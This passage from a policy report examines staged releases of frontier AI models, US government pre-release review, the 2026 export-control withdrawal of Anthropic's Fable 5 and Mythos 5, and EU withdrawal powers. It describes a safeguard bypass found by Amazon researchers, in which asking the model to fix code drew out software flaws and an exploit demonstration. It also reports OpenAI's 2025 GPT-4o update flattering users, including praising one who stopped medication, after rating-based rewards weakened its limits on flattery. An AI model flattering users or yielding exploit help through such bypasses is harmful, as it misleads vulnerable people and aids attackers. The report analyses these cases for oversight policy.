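4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
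5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order puts the 30 days of government access before the release to trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as coming before public release. The public might therefore have to wait for both the 30 days and the limited release. The order also states that it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement.

Little is known about how the arrangement works. Semafor reported that the government had finished the framework by 1 August, as the order required, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged the president to release the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still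 refusing to provide information about it.

Nobody outside the process can therefore tell which models qualify, what happens after a bad result, or how often developers have used the 30 days. GPT-5.6 is only a limited guide because OpenAI released it before the framework was finished.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for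 technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord applies to companies rather than to a particular release, but an auditor could make staged releases more useful by checking, for example, whether reports from the first users reach someone with the authority to delay a wider release. Government testers with 30 days and a single model would find that hard to check.

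However, no published deadline requires an audit before a model's release, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. But the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

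### What the first users can reveal

Developers can learn things from real use that they would be unlikely to learn from tests. Anthropic knew before April that Mythos Preview could find flaws, but it learned from working with partners and maintainers that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slowest part. By June, the company was shifting its support towards those tasks.

A limited release is also a good way to measure false alarms. OpenAI warned its first GPT-5.6 users that the safeguards might block or delay legitimate work, and asked for feedback to help it reduce these disruptions before the wider release. A company that does security work all day will discover within hours if a classifier blocks ordinary debugging.

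Carefully chosen users reveal much less about misuse. If one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, a random group of 20 would include one only about 0.2% of the time, and a vetted group would do so even less often. A preview without incidents is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards will withstand criminals. To find out whether they will, the developer has to pay people to attack the model, or widen access gradually enough that it can respond when the first real attackers arrive.

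OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after releasing it to about 20 companies. It had expected to add more companies in the second week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), but even a few hundred vetted companies would have been very different from the general public.

### How long the head start lasts

A limited release gives defenders time only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, using about a third as many output tokens.

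OpenAI made this comparison itself, using one test, and reported that Sol had not built a complete working attack on the browsers Chromium and Firefox on its own. Still, at least one rival had come close to Mythos Preview within 80 days of its announcement and put its model on general sale within 93. From then on, keeping Mythos Preview restricted protected people mainly from attackers who couldn't get past OpenAI's safeguards. Open-weight models come without enforceable safeguards. The UK institute estimates that they lag by four to seven months, so by that estimate one would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

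The value of the time also depends on how fast maintainers repair software and how fast users install the repairs. The dashboard's count of repairs rose from 421 in late August to 629 on 2 November, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would make about 280 repairs in 93 days and need about four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November. Some of those reports are duplicates or trivial, and maintainers may have made repairs that Anthropic doesn't know about. But Claude was also finding about 170 possible new flaws a day over the same period.

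Having more people repair software would therefore have helped at least as much as a longer head start, and it doesn't depend on how fast rivals move. Anthropic initially committed $100 million for use of the model and $4 million for open-source groups. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, but somebody still has to check them.

A company can fix flaws much faster in software it owns. In three weeks, business customers used a product based on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. These repairs are also a reason to doubt that defenders always need exclusive access to the strongest model, since many had plenty to repair with an ordinary one.

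The executive order at least assigns responsibility for acting on the findings. It directs the Treasury, working with the NSA and other agencies, to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and prioritizes repairs. If it has enough staff, the clearinghouse could reduce the work for maintainers who receive the same report from several AI companies. Its results so far do not seem to be public.

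It is also unclear how much harm the head start prevented. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that far more flaws were reported in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers had exploited was not growing from year to year. Restrictions on the strongest models may have helped, attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, or companies may have overstated the danger. Garrity prefers the last explanation, but the totals alone don't show which is correct.

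### The price of waiting

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how much revenue it lost by limiting access. The earlier rough estimate, which assumes a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, puts the cost of a delay at about $19 million a day, or about $240 million for 13 days and $3.4 billion for six months. Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost well under $3.4 billion, because Anthropic was a smaller company in the spring and was still selling other models. A company can also charge its first users. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

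Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases could also slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. This argument isn't very convincing for a single 13-day delay, which is about a tenth of the shortest estimate of the lag between closed and open models. It would be more convincing if every new model had to wait for months, or if companies couldn't predict how long the wait would be.

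### Unequal access and favoured firms

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced tools for defending software. By June, it had chosen about 200 organisations for early access to its model. A hospital outside the group had to wait for its suppliers to repair their products and couldn't use the model to check its own software.

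The chosen firms may also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products and could use a model that many smaller competitors couldn't buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also partners, and their cloud services were the main ways to reach the model other than through Anthropic itself. A developer that picks its first users has an incentive to favor its best customers and closest business partners.

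Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the 150 that joined in June, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to Mythos Preview. This is a good reason to begin with the makers of widely used software. It is a weaker reason to include a bank, unless its failure would spread to others, and it doesn't justify keeping the group small once the developer has safeguards that work.

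When the government helps to choose the partners, firms may also worry about political favouritism. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that even a well-meant checkpoint will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers an idea from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which companies would agree to give CAISI access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would let companies choose their own customers, but they would also be free to ignore a bad result.

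### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI's position in June shows why a company might feel unable to refuse. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after using export controls to force Anthropic's strongest models off the market. OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted that limit with the order Anthropic disputed but had to obey. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the government on the release before that order.

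Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt. This gives companies only limited protection, because a request is hard to challenge in court once a company has accepted it. A company that refused might win its case months later, after its model was out of date.

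Real licensing has some advantages over this arrangement. Under a published rule, companies would know what level of ability leads to a review, how long the review can last, who decides, and how to appeal. The government would also have to treat rivals alike. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether officials limited GPT-5.6 because of what it could do or because of who made it, even if the officials acted in good faith.

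Supporters of the framework can reply that the government had to act before Congress could write a law, and that the GPT-5.6 review ended quickly. BGR calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", but it is a lobbying firm, and some of its clients have an interest in avoiding stricter rules. Keeping the test itself secret is also defensible. Developers could train a model to score badly on a published test of hacking ability, and attackers might learn from the questions which weaknesses worry the NSA most.

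That argument supports keeping the test questions secret, but not the procedure. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should be only a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities, checks for changes made in post-training, and reports of incidents. The government could publish that sequence, the time limits and the number of models reviewed without revealing any test questions.

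## Withdrawing a model already in use

A government that reviews a model before release can ask for changes while few people depend on it. After a general release, it may have to take the model away from everyone who uses it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market three days after their launch. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argued that this withdrawal was largely why the Trump administration's arrangements for new AI models became a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) also describes them that way in *The Many Open Questions*, a later analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

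### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

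| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to stop everyone from using the model.

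The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its defences. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

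Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the withdrawal deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

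Officials still had some reason for caution. Fable 5's underlying model was better at hacking than any other on sale, so a wider bypass of its safeguards would have been much more dangerous than the one Amazon found. Officials couldn't rule out that someone would find one, although testers had already spent thousands of hours trying.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department didn't publish its order or explain the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, Commerce can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports on receipt. Commerce has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner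 inside the US also counts as an export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds this basis plausible but argues that its strength depends on what Commerce was trying to control. The law best fits the model's weights, which are technology that someone could send abroad. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the fault.

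Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers. The weakest argument is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using software on American servers, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Anthropic complied with the order and Commerce later lifted it, so the legal questions remain open.

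### What customers lost

Customers still had Anthropic's older models, and few could have come to depend heavily on the new ones after only three days. Nineteen days would have cost Anthropic about $350 million in lost sales, based on the earlier rough estimate of $19 million for each day of delay. The true figure was probably lower, because the company was smaller in June than in the autumn.

The withdrawal also took the models away from defenders. Defense One (2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, lost access to Mythos. So while the government was trying to gain time to strengthen its defences, some of its own experts had lost a tool for doing so. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 100 security specialists urged Washington to lift the ban for similar reasons.

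Foreign governments took the order as proof that Washington could cut them off from American AI overnight. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes politicians around the world panicking about their dependence on American AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, thinks some of the damage is permanent because customers now know they need a fallback. Many American businesses began discussing open models, the most capable of which are Chinese.

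### What the 19 days achieved

The most concrete result of the withdrawal was the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique Amazon found. It is harder to show that this justified withdrawing the model. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic could also have trained and installed the classifier while Fable 5 was running, so the withdrawal protected people only from what attackers might have done with the model during those 19 days.

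A partial withdrawal might have disrupted fewer users. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have sent it every request to look for flaws in code until the new classifier was ready. This would have annoyed many programmers, because the bypass looked so much like ordinary debugging that their requests would have been rerouted too, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

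Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing for joint research. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying the company also agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity. These promises may be useful for future models, but none required Fable 5 to be offline.

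The dispute also showed that there was no common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last two, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the scores, so officials and the company could have agreed on all four scores and still disagreed about the withdrawal.

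New safeguards reduced false alarms for customers in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that they would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI withdrew a faulty model in 2025 without being ordered to. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

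OpenAI publicly explained the fault twice over the following week. During reinforcement learning, it had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of the main one, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, and each had looked helpful on its own.

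The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process didn't include a test for flattery to check this. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Complaints spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in general use for about four days. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

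Some faults are too rare to find before release. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it. If 500 million users each had one conversation, it would appear about 5,000 times.

GPT-4o's flattery wasn't rare, though. Trial users had met it and liked it, so a larger trial using the same approval scores would probably have been just as reassuring. The fault became obvious when people posted their conversations and readers saw the model flattering someone else. Wide use therefore helped partly because it brought in people who judged the answers differently. A few sceptical reviewers with the power to delay the launch might have exposed the fault earlier.

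### What a workable withdrawal needs

OpenAI and Anthropic could act within about a day because they controlled the servers running their models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control once they publish the weights.

Somebody also has to notice the fault. A classifier can catch known kinds of misuse as they happen, but a company may learn of a new technique weeks after criminals began using it. Anthropic therefore keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so that its staff can study bypasses and look for patterns of misuse. It admits that this rule loses it some goodwill with customers, who have reason to worry about privacy. After the withdrawal, it also invited security researchers to report bypasses through a new programme and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around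 the clock.

Outsiders noticed both of the faults described here, which suggests that companies should make faults easy to report. The Amazon case could discourage researchers from reporting, because they may hesitate to share a modest finding if they expect it to shut down a product used by millions. A competitor may be too eager to share the same finding.

When a company withdraws a model, its customers need another one to use. OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic had Opus 4.8. To keep this option, a company has to store older versions and have enough chips to run one at short notice, and businesses have to check that their products still work with it. Going back doesn't help if the older version has the same fault, so a dangerous ability present for several generations is harder to remove this way than a recent training mistake.

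Finally, someone needs the authority and a reason to withdraw the model. OpenAI's staff had both, since the model's flattery was embarrassing the company and the old version was ready to restore. A company has much less reason to withdraw a popular model that harms strangers, or one it sincerely believes is safe, as Anthropic believed its model was. In such cases, only a court or a government can force a withdrawal.

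### What remains after a withdrawal

Switching off a model stops new answers but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Someone who used Fable 5 to find a flaw on 11 June could still exploit it on 13 June. A person who stopped taking medication after talking to GPT-4o might not start again just because OpenAI restored the previous version.

A rival that has saved enough of a model's answers can also use them to train its own model, which is called distillation. The US government has accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable. If the accusation is true, withdrawing Fable permanently would have prevented further copying, but some of its abilities would have remained available through Moonshot's K3.

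People also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some of them treated GPT-4o as a friend. Businesses also depend on models, because they build products around one model's behavior and prices. Both kinds of dependence grow with time, so withdrawing a model after three days is much easier than withdrawing it after a year.

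In the earlier formula, waiting therefore lowers R, the share of harm that someone can still prevent, and raises K, the loss from acting. A company or government that doubts a model's safety at launch has good reason to resolve that doubt in the first few weeks.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the legal power to withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company and, if these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its developer.

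If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or, when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It may first open a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer binding commitments. A developer that refuses an evaluation or ignores a required measure risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to give notice of a large training run. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

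This procedure would have answered many of the objections to the American order, but it is slower. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, whereas Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. The Commission does not seem to have ordered any company to withdraw a model yet, so nobody knows how quickly it could act in an emergency.

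The Commission's authority also stops at the EU's borders. A developer could comply by blocking European customers, and someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital. The United States can do more about American models, because the companies and many of their servers are under its jurisdiction.

### Amodei's proposal

A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that they should have to pass technical tests and audits. If a model fails, its release should be "blocked or reversed". A government agency or licensed private organisations would test models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research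 that could speed up the other three dangers.

Anthropic's objection to the June order is consistent with this proposal. Amodei wanted the power limited to those four dangers and based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Commerce acted on hacking, one of the four, but it hadn't published a standard for the model to meet, and it relied on a report from a company that had invested in Anthropic. Amodei's system would still have needed a way to deal with this situation, because the bypass turned up after Fable 5 had been extensively tested and launched. The difficult part of a law on reversing releases is deciding how much new evidence outweighs tests that a model has already passed.

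### Due process and disruption

Transformer supports government oversight of truly dangerous models, but it calls the American system "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold or formal testing. It adds that officials may simply have wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in an earlier dispute, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

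The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants a law that makes this power temporary, requires the government to disclose its use, lets companies challenge it in court, and possibly lets Congress overturn it. An order that expired after seven days, for example, would have made Commerce justify the order by 19 June or let Fable 5 return. A short deadline might make officials restore a dangerous model before they understood the problem, so the law could let a judge extend the order after seeing the evidence in private.

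Anthropic objects even more strongly to the standard of evidence. It argues that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, because no company knows how to prevent every bypass. The argument is self-interested but sound. Almost every model would trigger an alarm under this standard, so f, the false alarm rate, would be close to 1, as it is for the EU's compute threshold. But here each false alarm would remove a product that millions of people use.

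Frequent or unpredictable withdrawals could also make later ones less effective. A hospital that loses its AI model overnight may replace it with an open-weight one that it can run on its own computers, because nobody else can switch it off. If enough customers do the same, governments will find it much harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.
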